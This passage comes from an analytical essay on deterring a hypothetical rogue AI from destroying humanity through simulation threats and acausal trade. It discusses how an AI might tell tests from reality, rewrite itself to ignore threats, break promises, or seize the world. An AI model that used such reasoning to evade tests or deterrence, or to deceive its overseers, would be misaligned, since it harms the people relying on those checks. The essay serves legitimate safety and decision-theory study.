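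Turchin thinks such observers may be nearby, and suggests that humanity might be living in a zoo kept by an alien civilization. A zoo is part of the real world, so Hobson's objection doesn't apply to it, but the AI would still have to guess what the keepers wanted. Turchin also raises the possibility of a simulation that arises from the laws of nature, without anyone running it. If simulations of this kind were the only reality, the AI couldn't dismiss them as unreal, but it also wouldn't have to fear punishment, because nobody could punish it.

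His other reply concerns developers who test an AI in a simulation before releasing a copy of it. If the AI attacks during the test, they won't release it, and it will never make a real paperclip. If it behaves well, its released copy may make some, so the AI's choice in the simulation affects the real world. The argument works only if the AI is unsure whether it is still being tested, because an AI that knew it had been released would no longer need to pass the test.

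It also requires a different simulator from Nelson's. His friendly AI would have no reason to release a rogue AI in 2050, so the AI must suspect that ordinary developers are testing it. Ordinary developers would have a much harder time fooling it. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *What if we make it think it’s in a simulation?* lists several ways an AI could tell a simulation from reality. For instance, unlike the real world, most test environments contain neither a plausible explanation of how the AI came to exist nor far more computing resources than it needs to run.

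Turchin suggests that simulators could make the AI believe it was much older and more capable than it was, perhaps the size of a galaxy, so that it wouldn't take its growth as proof that it was free. Deceiving an AI about its abilities would probably take a mind far more capable than the AI's. Nelson's friendly AI might be able to do this, but it would have to offer some reward other than release.

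## Whether an AI could make itself immune to the threat

Even an AI that wants C, and so has something to lose in a simulation, might prevent Nelson's promise from ever influencing it. In May 2010, a participant in an online discussion of the scheme argued that a rogue AI has an incentive to rewrite itself before it looks at the outside world, so that it can no longer understand such threats.

The argument depends on the order of events inside the simulation, where the rogue AI's rewrite of itself comes before Nelson's threat, even though he published the threat 33 years before the AI existed. The friendly AI has to start the copy in the same state as the original, so if the original rewrote itself before reading anything, the copy will too. When Nelson's message reaches the copy, the copy can't take it in. Punishing the copy wouldn't change how such AIs behave, so the friendly AI has no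 reason to do it. The real rogue AI can foresee all this, rewrite itself and take the Earth.

The participant repeated the argument in a later discussion, where somebody replied that people might intend to punish the copy whether or not they expected it to rewrite itself. A rewritten copy would attack, and the friendly AI would shut it down like any other. An AI that realized this would gain nothing by rewriting itself, so it might decide not to.

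Timing is also a problem, because an AI that learns from human writing, as today's language models do, could absorb Nelson's promise before it was able to rewrite itself. An AI that has read nothing wouldn't know about Nelson. It might work out for itself that somebody could threaten it through a simulation, but then it could also work out that somebody might punish AIs for making themselves immune to threats.

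The objection also works only if the friendly AI can tell from the rogue AI's design that it is immune, without running a copy of it. If the friendly AI runs a copy, sees the rewrite and loses interest, the easiest thing to do next is to switch the copy off, because letting it finish C would take more computing power. Being switched off is the penalty Nelson threatened.

### A game with two stubborn players

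The AI can either stay open to threats or make itself immune to them. People with a friendly AI can either never copy immune AIs or copy and punish them even though they are immune.

Suppose the AI gives itself a 1% chance of being the copy if people would copy AIs like it. Nelson's values for the AI are still 1 for an unpunished attack and 0.999 for sparing humanity. For people, humanity's survival counts as 100 and running the simulations counts as -1, after allowing for how likely each history is. All the numbers except Nelson's two are illustrative.

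| | People skip immune AIs | People punish immune AIs too |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI stays open to threats** | AI 0.999, people 99 | AI 0.999, people 99 |
| **The AI makes itself immune** | AI 1, people 0 | AI 0.99, people −1 |

If the AI knows that people will skip immune AIs, it should become immune and get a payoff of 1. If it knows that they will punish immune AIs too, it should stay open to the threat and get 0.999, because immunity would bring it only 0.99. People who know that the AI is already immune should skip it, since punishing it would only use up resources. Each side therefore wants to commit to a policy first, so that the other has to adjust.

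If both sides commit to their policies without waiting, the rogue AI destroys humanity in one history and people waste resources punishing its copy in the other. The AI also does worse on average than if it had held back.

If the AI stays open to the threat, people get the same result whether or not they would punish immune AIs. Such a policy helps people only by discouraging AIs from becoming immune, so the AI must know or guess the policy before it rewrites itself.

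The AI will rarely be sure whether people would punish immune AIs, so let x be the probability it gives to this. With D set at 1, immunity is worth 1 − xs, so the AI should stay open if xs is greater than 1 − G. This is the earlier break-even condition with s multiplied by x. If s is 1%, the AI should stay open if x is above 10%. If s is only 0.2%, x has to be above 50%. An AI that can rewrite itself is therefore harder to deter, but deterrence is still possible.

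Nelson's original promise makes no exception for immune AIs, since he would switch off any copy that attacked. His later Open Promise leaves the choice of promise to a future AI, and people don't have to do anything if that AI finds no promise that would have helped enough. This would happen if all rogue AIs rewrote themselves to be immune without considering how people might respond, because no promise would have stopped them. If rogue AIs do consider the response, the best promise may be one to punish immune AIs, because it could have deterred them from making themselves immune.

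### Commitment races

This contest is an example of a more general problem. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their present options came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and not retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputation. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel wins, so both want to do it as early as possible, but if they do it at the same moment, they crash.

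An agent chooses "early" here if it chooses before learning about the other's choice, whatever the date. Nelson wrote in 2007, but a friendly AI that decides in 2050 whether to punish immune AIs, after studying how rogue AIs behave, is choosing second, while a rogue AI that rewrites itself without knowing the friendly AI's choice is choosing first. To keep the first move, people would have to settle the policy in advance and stick to it whatever they later learned about rogue AIs.

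An AI that chooses before learning about the other side may choose badly. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They use different formulas for a fair bargain, so they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. When they meet many years later, their rules force them into all-out war. Both would have done better if they had learned more before committing, but each had a reason to commit first.

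Nelson and the rogue AI could disagree in a similar way. People might think asking to keep their own planet is reasonable, while the AI might consider any demand backed by a penalty to be bullying. Kokotajlo wasn't certain that commitment races were a big problem, but in 2020 he added a note calling them one of the most important things to think about.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who also works on decision theory, replied in the comments that such races happen only between agents that act like idiots when an opponent seems committed. His example was the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Suppose Yudkowsky is making the proposal and thinks $5 each is fair, but the other player threatens to refuse anything below $6. Yudkowsky would offer the $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player would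 then expect slightly less than $5, so the threat would gain him nothing, however early he committed to it. The two would still reach a deal about five times in six.

Whether a rogue AI following this rule would spare humanity depends on what it considers fair. In the table, people gain 100 if the threat works and lose 1 by running the simulations. If the AI thinks people are entitled to nothing, it should spare them with a probability just below 1%, so that the threat isn't worth making. If that loss were a thousand times smaller, the probability should fall by the same factor. But if the AI thinks people are entitled to the Earth, Nelson is asking for no more than a fair share, and it can agree.

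Another commenter, who had been thinking about the problem since 2009, didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's example into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic difficulty he couldn't resolve. He had only been describing what a solution would need to look like.

Kokotajlo thought that truly rational agents would probably handle these situations well, but he wasn't confident that people would build such agents. A young AI might pick up a cruder way of deciding and be caught in a race before it learned a better way. He suggested that an AI could wait to think about what hostile agents might have committed to until it had found a good way to bargain. This is less drastic than the rewrite in the 2010 objection, because the AI can still consider the threat later. The delay would help humanity only if the AI also put off the attack.

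Making commitments more flexible may not end the race. An updateless agent's policy can allow for many possible situations, but DiGiovanni argued in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that such an agent still has an incentive to make its decisions depend as little as possible on the other side's. If both agents do this, they can end up making incompatible demands.

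DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could promise to back down if the demands clashed, but might worry that the other would then demand more. People have the same difficulty with immune AIs. A rule to leave them alone would save resources, but it would give rogue AIs a reason to become immune.

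DiGiovanni is looking for changes that would leave every side better off, however each would otherwise have bargained. One is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that an AI gives its successor so that anyone threatening the successor will target that goal instead of what the AI originally cared about. The successor gives in as often as before, but a threat that is carried out does less damage. In a version of Nelson's scheme that threatened copies with torture, a surrogate goal might prevent the torture while leaving the AI just as easy to deter. It would do less to change Nelson's own threat, because people can already penalize the copy very easily by switching it off.

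Existing results on when agents would agree to such changes also assume that each agent can check how the other's commitments would have changed under different choices. The two sides in Nelson's attack are in separate histories, so they can only predict each other.

### Refusing every threat

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit examined a policy of always ignoring threats, which he distinguished from warnings. Saying that I will do something unless you obey is a warning if doing it would be worse only for you, and a threat if it would be worse for both of us. Creating the copy uses up people's resources, so Nelson's plan as a whole is a threat. Once the copy is running, switching it off leaves people no worse off, so that part is only a warning.

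Parfit imagined two people on a desert island who can each see what the other is disposed to do. One always carries out his threats, and he forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow up the island with a bomb. The other man makes himself into someone who always ignores threats. Threatening him is now pointless, so he is free. Then the man with the bomb forgets about the change and demands a coconut. The other refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational for the man to change himself but irrational for him to refuse when he knew the bomb would go off.

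A rogue AI that makes itself immune takes the same risk. Immunity protects it from people who notice its immunity and adjust, but not from people who have already bound their friendly AI to punish every attacker. A resolution to ignore threats would also be fragile, because the AI might reconsider after reading Nelson's message and give in. To make itself immune, it would have to change its code.

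Participants in a later discussion of this policy pointed out that an agent who refuses threats should still dodge a falling boulder, because nobody dropped it to influence anyone. The agent should also pay rent, because a landlord who evicts tenants for not paying usually wants to replace them with ones who pay, and would do so even if the prospect of eviction influenced nobody.

By this standard, Nelson's simulation is a threat, since people would create it only to influence rogue AIs. The safety tests that Turchin expects developers to run are not threats, because developers would refuse to release an AI that killed its simulated makers even if they had no hope of influencing its behavior. An AI that ignored threats would therefore still have a reason to behave well if it thought it might be in such a test. To remove that reason too, it would have to stop considering that it might be in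 a simulation.

### Immunity that nobody planned

Some AIs might be immune to the threat from the start. The "deterrence-proof" AIs in Nelson's *Things that could go wrong* include four that never take into account the possibility that they are in a simulation: one that attacks too soon, one that wrongly reasons the possibility away, and two that were programmed or evolved to assume that their world is real.

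Nelson called all four irrational. With his payoffs and s at 1%, an AI that never considers simulations gets 0.99, when it could have had 0.999 by sparing humanity. But it loses out only if s is above the break-even probability. If people are so unlikely to run the simulations that s falls below that level, an AI that assumes it is real does slightly better than one that spares humanity just in case.

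It may also be sensible for the AI to attack without first thinking about simulations, because people might switch it off while it was thinking. If the chance of that was more than about 0.9%, the AI would do better to attack at once than to think first and then spare humanity, even with s at 1%.

The two built-in assumptions are harder to justify by the AI's own goals, but the AI may keep them anyway. Programmers who believe that their own world is real might tell the AI that its world is real too. Once the AI is certain of this, it sees no harm in believing it and has no reason to remove the belief. An evolved assumption may have helped the AI's ancestors survive and multiply, even if it does not help the AI calculate C.

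Nelson didn't call an AI irrational for having an ultimate goal of never letting rewards or punishments manipulate it. Such an AI might lose C by refusing to cooperate, but it would get something else it wanted. He also didn't call AIs irrational if they copy themselves or have goals that lie outside any simulation. Arguments about probability can't show any of these AIs that they are mistaken about what they want.

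*Things that could go wrong (version 2)*, his updated list from 2012, includes the possibility that an AI treats the scheme as coercion and has a policy of ignoring coercion or retaliating against it. Unlike an ultimate goal, such a policy can be a mistake by the AI's own standards, because it benefits the AI only if it discourages enough threats to outweigh the penalties it brings.

Retaliation would be worse for humanity than indifference. An AI that could spare people with almost no sacrifice might do so if it were never threatened, but kill them if it objected to Nelson's promise. Suppose the promise would deter one rogue AI in a thousand but provoke two in a thousand that would otherwise have left people alone. The promise would then cause more deaths than it prevented.

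By 2012 Nelson also had doubts about AIXItl, the limited version of AIXI he had used in his coin puzzle. He wrote that it can't act constructively in situations where it knows of computers at least as powerful as itself. Most futures that go well for people would contain such computers, so AIXItl would have difficulty conceiving of many of the simulations meant to deter it, and this limitation could make it immune.

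He considered a friendly AI that might be equally hard to influence. Its way of making decisions could lead it to spend limited resources on deterrence automatically, even if people in 2050 didn't want it to. If it also punished immune AIs, people couldn't choose not to punish them to save resources, and a rogue AI that predicted this would have less reason to become immune.

The 2010 objection assumes that a very intelligent AI would find and remove its own weakness. In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Stephen Casper proposes that even a superintelligence might have lasting flaws that lead it to make obviously bad decisions in rare situations. Such a flaw must do little harm in ordinary situations, and people must be able to introduce it through design or training.

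In one of Casper's examples, an agent that reasons causally plays a game against a very accurate predictor. The agent picks one of two boxes, losing $1 if the predictor expected that choice and gaining $3 if it didn't. The agent loses a dollar every time, but it keeps playing because it ignores that the predictor has modeled its choice. An agent like this could be highly capable in most other situations. But Casper's case rests on thought experiments like this one, so it doesn't show that an AI able to rewrite itself would keep such a flaw.

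Casper's hypothesis could also work against Nelson's attack. The assumption that one is not in a simulation seems to have all four properties, and it would make an AI harder to deter. Casper discusses the opposite belief, that one may well be in a simulation, as a weakness people could give an AI to keep it under control, for example by telling it that they had simulated its precursors before building them.

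Casper warns that this belief might fade over time if the AI saw no sign of simulators. A rogue AI that spared humanity in 2040 might be confident by 2060 that it was not in a simulation, and attack then. Nelson's original demand that the AI rewrite its own code to become friendly would guard against this, as would Matolcsi's similar condition.

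## Replacing the threat with an exchange between possible AIs

An AI that refuses every threat might still accept an offer. Participants in an online discussion of Nelson's scheme reworked it into an offer, which a later participant credited mainly to a user called norman noman. In this version, the friendly AI and the rogue AI that might have come first each give the other's goals a small share of their own world. For example, the rogue AI leaves people a planet and the friendly AI makes some paperclips. The later participant thought neither side could gain from committing first in this version, but was undecided about whether the world really works this way.

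This is a form of acausal trade, in which agents who can't interact each act on a prediction of what the other would do. The obvious difficulty is that whichever AI comes first gives something up and gets nothing back in its own world.

### Paying after losing the toss

A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging has the same structure. Omega, a being that reliably predicts people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 after tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for the money.

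Paying loses you $100 and can't change the toss. But before the toss, you would have chosen a policy of paying, because it is worth $4,950 on average (0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100). An updateless agent therefore pays the $100.

In June 2010, a participant in another online discussion used this case to model Nelson's idea. The rogue AI is like the person who lost the toss. It gives up a little control over its world because the friendly AI would have given it something if history had gone the other way. The friendly AI is like Omega, except that Omega wants nothing for itself and seems happy to pay, whereas a friendly AI that has come first has to give up resources to help people in a history that didn't happen. So both AIs are in the position of the person asked for $100.

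### How both sides can gain

Suppose that a friendly AI has a 10% chance of coming first and a rogue AI has a 90% chance. The rogue AI would give up one millionth of its world, and the friendly AI would give up one hundred-thousandth of its own. These numbers are illustrative. The table shows what share of a world each side gets.

| | Friendly AI first (10%) | Rogue AI first (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
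| Rogue AI's goals, no exchange | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Rogue AI's goals, with exchange | 0.00001 | 0.999999 | 0.9000001 |
| Human goals, no exchange | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Human goals, with exchange | 0.99999 | 0.000001 | 0.0999999 |

The rogue AI gains slightly on average because, although it is nine times as likely to give as to receive, it receives ten times as much as it gives. It would refuse the exchange if it received less than nine times as much as it gave.

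On average, people lose exactly as many resources as the rogue AI gains. They still benefit if they care about more than total resources, because the exchange lets humanity survive in the 90% of cases when it would otherwise have died out. Let v be the value of survival on a millionth of a world, as a fraction of the value of a whole friendly world. The exchange is worthwhile for people if 0.9 × v is greater than 0.1 × 0.00001, so v must be above about 1.1 millionths. Somebody who values resources in proportion to their amount would put v at exactly one millionth and turn the exchange down, but somebody who thinks that keeping everyone alive matters a great deal, even on one planet, would put v far higher and accept.

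A higher v also means that people would be willing to give up much more of the friendly world. If v is 1%, they would benefit from giving up any share below about 9%, while the rogue AI would accept any share above nine millionths. The largest acceptable share is about 10,000 times the smallest, and the two AIs can't meet to negotiate. Each could try to be the first to commit to a share that favors it, so the commitment races that made Nelson's threat risky could happen again over the size of the share.

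In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Lucius Bushnaq compared the problem to dividing a pie. If Bob would win a fight with Alice over the pie with probability p, they might agree that he gets a slice of roughly size p. With a 10% chance of winning, people could hope for far more than one planet. But Bushnaq didn't know whether the slice would keep humanity alive for an hour or a billion years.

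### A rogue AI or a dead world

The June 2010 participant concluded from the model that a friendly AI is still by far the best outcome, but that a rogue AI is much better than a disaster that ends civilization and leaves no AI at all. A rogue AI can trade with the friendly AI that might have existed, while after such a disaster there would be nothing to trade.

The argument justifies only a small sacrifice. If v is 1%, it is worth giving up at most half a percentage point of the chance of a friendly AI to turn a 50% chance of disaster into a 50% chance of a rogue AI that trades. If v is one millionth, that limit is 10,000 times smaller. The participant likewise said only that people should accept a negligible reduction in the chance of a friendly AI.

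Another participant suggested preparing an AI that was probably not friendly and launching it if some other catastrophe became certain, but admitted that this could easily go wrong. They added that a rogue AI would also affect any aliens nearby, so one that did not trade could be worse than a dead world, which would not affect them.

When asked later, the argument's author said it was still their best guess, but with less confidence. Other analogies gave the opposite result, and the original argument was not much more rigorous than those analogies. The author also couldn't see how anyone could use the conclusion.

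### What the exchange no longer needs, and what it needs instead

Unlike Nelson's attack, the exchange doesn't require the AI to doubt whether it is the original. The rogue AI can be certain that it came first, that its world is real and that no friendly AI will ever exist there, and still have the same reasons for sparing people. Testing for a simulation, for however long, wouldn't change those reasons.

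Unlike Nelson's plan, the exchange also isn't a threat by Parfit's standard, because carrying it out is better for both sides, at least as they judge it before either AI exists. An AI can escape Nelson's penalty by making itself unable to understand threats, but if it made itself unable to understand offers, it would only lose what it would have received in the exchange.

The exchange, however, requires the rogue AI to be updateless. An AI that reasons causally will see that the friendly AI's side of the exchange belongs to a history that didn't happen, and that nothing it does now can bring it about. The exchange therefore can't influence such an AI, whereas Nelson's scheme can deter it if it is uncertain enough about whether it is in a simulation.

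The friendly AI needs the same outlook. Otherwise it will give in to the same temptation as the promiser and keep everything once it has come first. One commenter on Matolcsi's post rejected this outlook, saying they cared only about the real world and saw no reason to pretend otherwise. Another found that position puzzling. If the first commenter's position is right, a person may want to bind their later self, even though the later self knows more about which world is real.

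The disagreement matters less if both histories happen, for example as branches of a quantum multiverse. A rogue AI that wants as many paperclips as possible everywhere then has a reason to care about paperclips in the friendly AI's branch, without having to value a world that never existed. But it still has to treat its own choice as connected to a choice in a branch it can't affect.

The exchange also requires the rogue AI to value results that it didn't bring about itself. In Nelson's attack, a copy of the rogue AI calculates C. In the exchange, the friendly AI might calculate C in a world where the rogue AI never existed. The rogue AI would accept this exchange if it only wants somebody to calculate C, but not if it wants to do the calculation itself.

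### Predicting an AI that never existed

Each AI must also make its choice depend on the other's. If the friendly AI would hand over its hundred-thousandth no matter what the rogue AI did, the rogue AI could take that share in one history and still kill everyone in the other.

Nate Soares made this point in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, the essay that Matolcsi was answering. Soares objects to the idea that AIs reasoning in this way are naturally generous to one another. In his example, Omega's little sister, Omicron, puts $1 million in one box and $1,000 in another and lets you take one or both. A sensible agent holds back only when doing so gets it more, and Omicron fills both boxes whatever you decide, so the agent takes both.

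He applies this to a person who has locked a rogue AI in a box and will release it in exchange for half the universe. The AI promises to pay, and the person releases it. Later, the AI asks whether the person would have refused if it had been planning to cheat. If the person was only guessing, they would have released it anyway, so it keeps everything. To avoid this, the person would have to understand the AI's mind well enough to tell an honest AI from a dishonest one. Soares thinks that somebody who could do that could probably build a friendly AI instead.

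This is a strong argument against people making deals with a rogue AI that they have just built. It is weaker against Nelson's friendly AI, which may be as intelligent as the rogue AI and can take its time. But the friendly AI has no rogue AI to examine, so it has to work out what one would have done.

Researchers have studied simpler versions of this problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) considers players that are computer programs and have some access to each other's code. Without that access, the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. In the paper's experiments, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could last and the amount that emerged when more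 successful programs spread at the expense of others. The programs didn't have to identify each other exactly, which is encouraging for AIs that can only guess at each other's design. But each program's belief about its opponent depended on the opponent's actual code, whereas the friendly AI has to work from general knowledge of what people might have built.

It may also be that only one AI can predict the other. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn what it will do. It examines whether this helps cooperation in every game or sometimes makes things worse. One-way prediction would not be enough for the exchange, because if only the friendly AI could predict the other side, the rogue AI could not know whether sparing people earned it anything.

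In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, two players watch a simulation of themselves playing the same game before they choose. The simulated players may have watched a simulation too, and so on down. Because the simulations look exactly like reality, no player knows whether it is real. Suppose both players follow a rule to cooperate unless some simulation below them showed the other defecting. Defecting then benefits only a real player, because if a simulated player defects, its opponents in the levels above see this and defect too.

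Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player, defecting against a cooperator 5, and mutual defection 1, and that players care only about the real result. Defecting then gives a player 5 if it is real and 1 if it is simulated, while cooperating gives 3 in either case, so the player should cooperate if its chance of being real is below 50%. Doubt about whether it is simulated can therefore lead a player to cooperate without any outside threat. However, both players exist and watch the same simulation, which is not true of the friendly AI and the rogue AI.

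If the friendly AI can predict the rogue AI only by simulating it in detail, the simulated AI could wonder whether it was real, as in Nelson's scheme. The exchange still wouldn't depend on this doubt, but an AI that wasn't updateless might respond to it.

### Matolcsi's offer

Matolcsi considers his plan to reward simulated AIs basically the same as acausal trade, but finds it easier to think clearly about simulations. One commenter thought the simulations were a distraction and wanted the post to include only the case for trade.

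Under his offer, an AI that spares people gets ten planets, less an amount proportional to how many it killed while taking over. It can earn up to ten more by improving the Earth in ways that both its inhabitants and the simulators accept. It still gets two planets if it permanently leaves some people alive and free, or if it kills everyone but runs conscious copies of them on a computer.

The deduction is unlikely to restrain an AI during the takeover itself. Matolcsi points out that losing a few planets matters little to an AI compared with improving its chance to be the first to take over and gain the whole universe. If using nuclear weapons against a country would help it take over, his argument wouldn't deter it. The exchange might therefore save humanity without preventing an AI from killing billions of people.

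Matolcsi tries to keep the offer from being a threat, partly for moral reasons and partly because an AI might have a policy of ignoring threats. Even an AI that refuses would usually get a server to live on, so it would be better off than if nobody had simulated it. One commenter warned against making strong commitments, since acausal trade could be dangerous. Matolcsi agreed that failing to find a good way to handle blackmail would be frightening. He proposed a narrower pledge, to go ahead if no serious new drawbacks appeared and the tradeoffs still looked roughly as they did in 2024.

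*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word. People couldn't punish it, and it would have no reason to spend a substantial fraction of the universe on them. Matolcsi's offer avoids the first problem because the reward comes from people in another history who did keep control, and it avoids the second because the AI would have to give up very little.

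A critic of Soares's essay made a similar point about size. The critic accepted several of its arguments but thought they didn't rule out an AI spending between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on people. Much of the essay is about whether an AI would give up half the universe, which would be far harder to get through a trade. The critic agreed that an AI might still kill huge numbers of people in a conflict or in a rush to gain power.

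### How much the winners could pay

Matolcsi quotes a more serious objection to the small version, which Soares made in the comments on the essay. It concerns what a 10% or 20% chance of success means. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches of different weights. A person who gives humanity a 20% chance might think that it succeeds in a fifth of the branches. But they might be 20% confident that it succeeds in nearly all of them and 80% confident that it fails in nearly all of them. Soares leans towards the second view. By analogy, he says, someone might think there is more than a one-in-a-billion chance that the speed of light can be exceeded, without expecting one photon in every billion to exceed it.

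If humanity has failed in nearly every branch, people in the few successful ones have little to trade with. Suppose success would have needed 75 lucky quantum events, each with an even chance. The successful branches then have a weight of 1 in 2^75, or about one in 38 sextillion. Soares estimates that these people would struggle to buy a single star for the other branches even if they gave up everything they had.

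The exchange becomes impossible if the friendly branches have too little weight relative to the rogue ones. A rogue AI that values resources in proportion to their amount wants at least q/p times what it gives up. When q/p is 9, one hundred-thousandth of a friendly world is enough to compensate the rogue AI for a millionth of its own. If sparing people delays the rogue AI for a year and loses it one part in five billion of the reachable universe, the friendly branches need at least one five-billionth of the rogue branches' weight, even if they hand over everything. Matolcsi accepts that if the chance of a friendly AI were one in a billion, it would be hard to compensate a rogue AI for a year's delay.

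He doubts that the chance is anywhere near that low. He also sees no reason to count only civilizations that branch off from today onward. Those that branched off 200 years ago could make the same offer, as long as they resemble this one enough for the AI to expect it. If a tenth of those civilizations succeed, each successful one has nine failed ones to help, which gives the same odds as in the example.

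Soares answered that going further back has a drawback. People who branched off very recently care about those who are about to die, but almost all of them are about to die themselves. Success is more likely among people who branched off long ago, but they have many doomed civilizations to choose from. Matolcsi replied that only the ratio of successes to failures matters. That ratio does determine how much help the winners can provide, but not whether they would want to help strangers.

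Another commenter tried to put a lower limit on the chance. Suppose the risk of disaster would have been one in ten billion higher if Soares had never been born. Quantum events 35 years earlier could have determined whether he or somebody like him was born, so those events alone would have changed the odds by far more than 1 in 2^75.

Soares agreed that 75 lucky events starting 50 years ago would very likely be enough, because they could change who was born. For a doomed world starting from the present, his best guess was that it would take more than 75, though he hadn't considered it in detail. He said he had chosen 75 because that is the point where the winners can no longer give up a whole star, not because he had estimated the odds. His reply leaves the argument about the last few years open, but it concedes most of the argument if people who branched off decades ago would agree to the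 exchange.

### When the coin is a fact of logic

Soares's second reading of the 20% creates a deeper problem. If building a friendly AI is too hard for any civilization like this one, no branch contains a friendly AI for the rogue AI to trade with, however far back the counting starts.

Counterfactual mugging has a similar version, in which Omega checks whether some very distant digit of pi is even instead of tossing a coin. You could have given this a 50% chance before learning the digit, even though the answer could never have been different. An agent that still pays after learning the digit is updateless about logic as well as about events. A rogue AI of this kind could trade with a friendly AI that would have existed if the problem had been easier, even after proving that the problem wasn't easier.

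A participant in an April 2025 discussion developed a similar idea. The friendly AI would simulate rogue AIs in worlds where mathematics and logic seem to prove that humans nearly always lose. A rogue AI could then never be completely sure that nobody existed to reward it, even if it had worked out that its victory was inevitable. The proposal would reward AIs for being kind to all weaker agents, since the simulators could care about any of them.

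Matolcsi thought people should eventually try to trade across differences of this kind, but that it might not work at all. An AI that doubts logic has little basis for guessing what its simulators want, and it might wonder whether to protect humans, octopuses or rocks. He preferred to begin with nearby branches where either humans or AIs had won and expand from there.

### Whether the winners would choose to pay

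The winners may have enough resources for the exchange and still refuse it. Matolcsi accepts that it is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible and so would rather fill ten planets with it than one. Soares guessed that one big universe might be more than twice as good as two half its size, because people can do more together. Another participant replied that a trillion people hardly benefit from having a second trillion in the same place. Somebody else objected that this reply confuses whether people would enjoy meeting others with whether it is good for those others to exist.

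Matolcsi's answer doesn't need everyone to agree. He would contribute from his own share of the future's resources, and he expects that others who lived through the danger would too. This requires a future in which individuals control some resources and can spend them on projects most people consider wasteful. If a friendly AI instead acted for everybody on a total utilitarian's values, nobody would contribute.

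Soares also expected competition from rogue AIs in other doomed branches. One might outbid the humans by offering two planets of paperclips for one planet of staples. But this competitor would need unusual goals. If both AIs value resources in strict proportion to their amount, and neither can make the goods more efficiently, one side's average gain is the other's average loss, so at least one will refuse. Human buyers have an advantage because many people care much more about saving the first planet than about adding another to the millions they already own. A rival whose goals are nearly complete could have the same advantage.

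Soares finds it more likely that aliens in this universe would buy recordings of human minds from the rogue AI when they met it. Some might give those minds a good life, while others might have stranger plans for them. He thinks "the AIs will kill us all" is still a fair summary, with this possibility as a footnote. He also thinks a rescue by a distant civilization wouldn't be humanity's own doing. Matolcsi disagrees, arguing that a decision to make the exchange here is evidence that similar people elsewhere would decide the same way. This is more plausible the more closely the winners resemble people alive now.

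### Building an AI that wants to trade

Nelson and Matolcsi both take the rogue AI's goals as given. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) suggests that builders who don't know how to give an AI human values could at least make it willing to trade. They would give it a wish that it can't fulfill alone but other AIs easily can. In Bostrom's example, the AI wants each of the alien AIs throughout the multiverse to build a "cookie", a small object such as a particular one-megabyte file. In return, it would let those AIs influence what it does. If some of them cared about people, it would have a reason to look after the people around it.

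The file must take few resources to make and be easy for human programmers to specify. A superintelligence must be able to guess what it is, but a civilization like ours must not be able to, because the trade is meant for AIs that can offer something in return. The file also should not turn up by accident.

Bostrom combines the wish with whatever other goal the AI has. Leaving out a tiny extra term, the AI maximizes:

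U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂)

U₁ measures success at the AI's main goal, which might be making paperclips. U₂ is the fraction of independently created alien AIs that build a cookie, and γ sets how much weight U₂ gets. With γ at 0.1 and 100 billion galaxies available, Bostrom says that the AI would give up a billion galaxies to raise U₂ by one percentage point. His formula gives a hundred million, because one percentage point raises U by only a thousandth. He then supposes that the aliens capture 1% of the gains, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have 1% of the influence over their decisions. He concludes that people would get a thousand galaxies, but the corrected figure is a hundred, which is still far more than people need to survive.

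Bostrom notes that an AI might care only about paperclips it made itself and ignore far-fetched possibilities, so other worlds would have nothing to offer it. The proposal's added wish would give even this AI a reason to trade. But the builders would have to instill the wish before they lost control, whereas Nelson wanted a method that would work on an AI whose makers had taken no precautions.

Buyers and sellers may also try to cheat. If U₂ counted every AI, aliens could copy themselves to gain influence, much as the two sides in the measure war would, so Bostrom counts only AIs that arose independently. And if many other AIs want the same cookie, each can leave the others to trade for it. Bostrom suggests counting only cookies that aliens build specifically to trade with this AI. Successful civilizations in Matolcsi's scheme could also be tempted to leave others to provide the ten planets.
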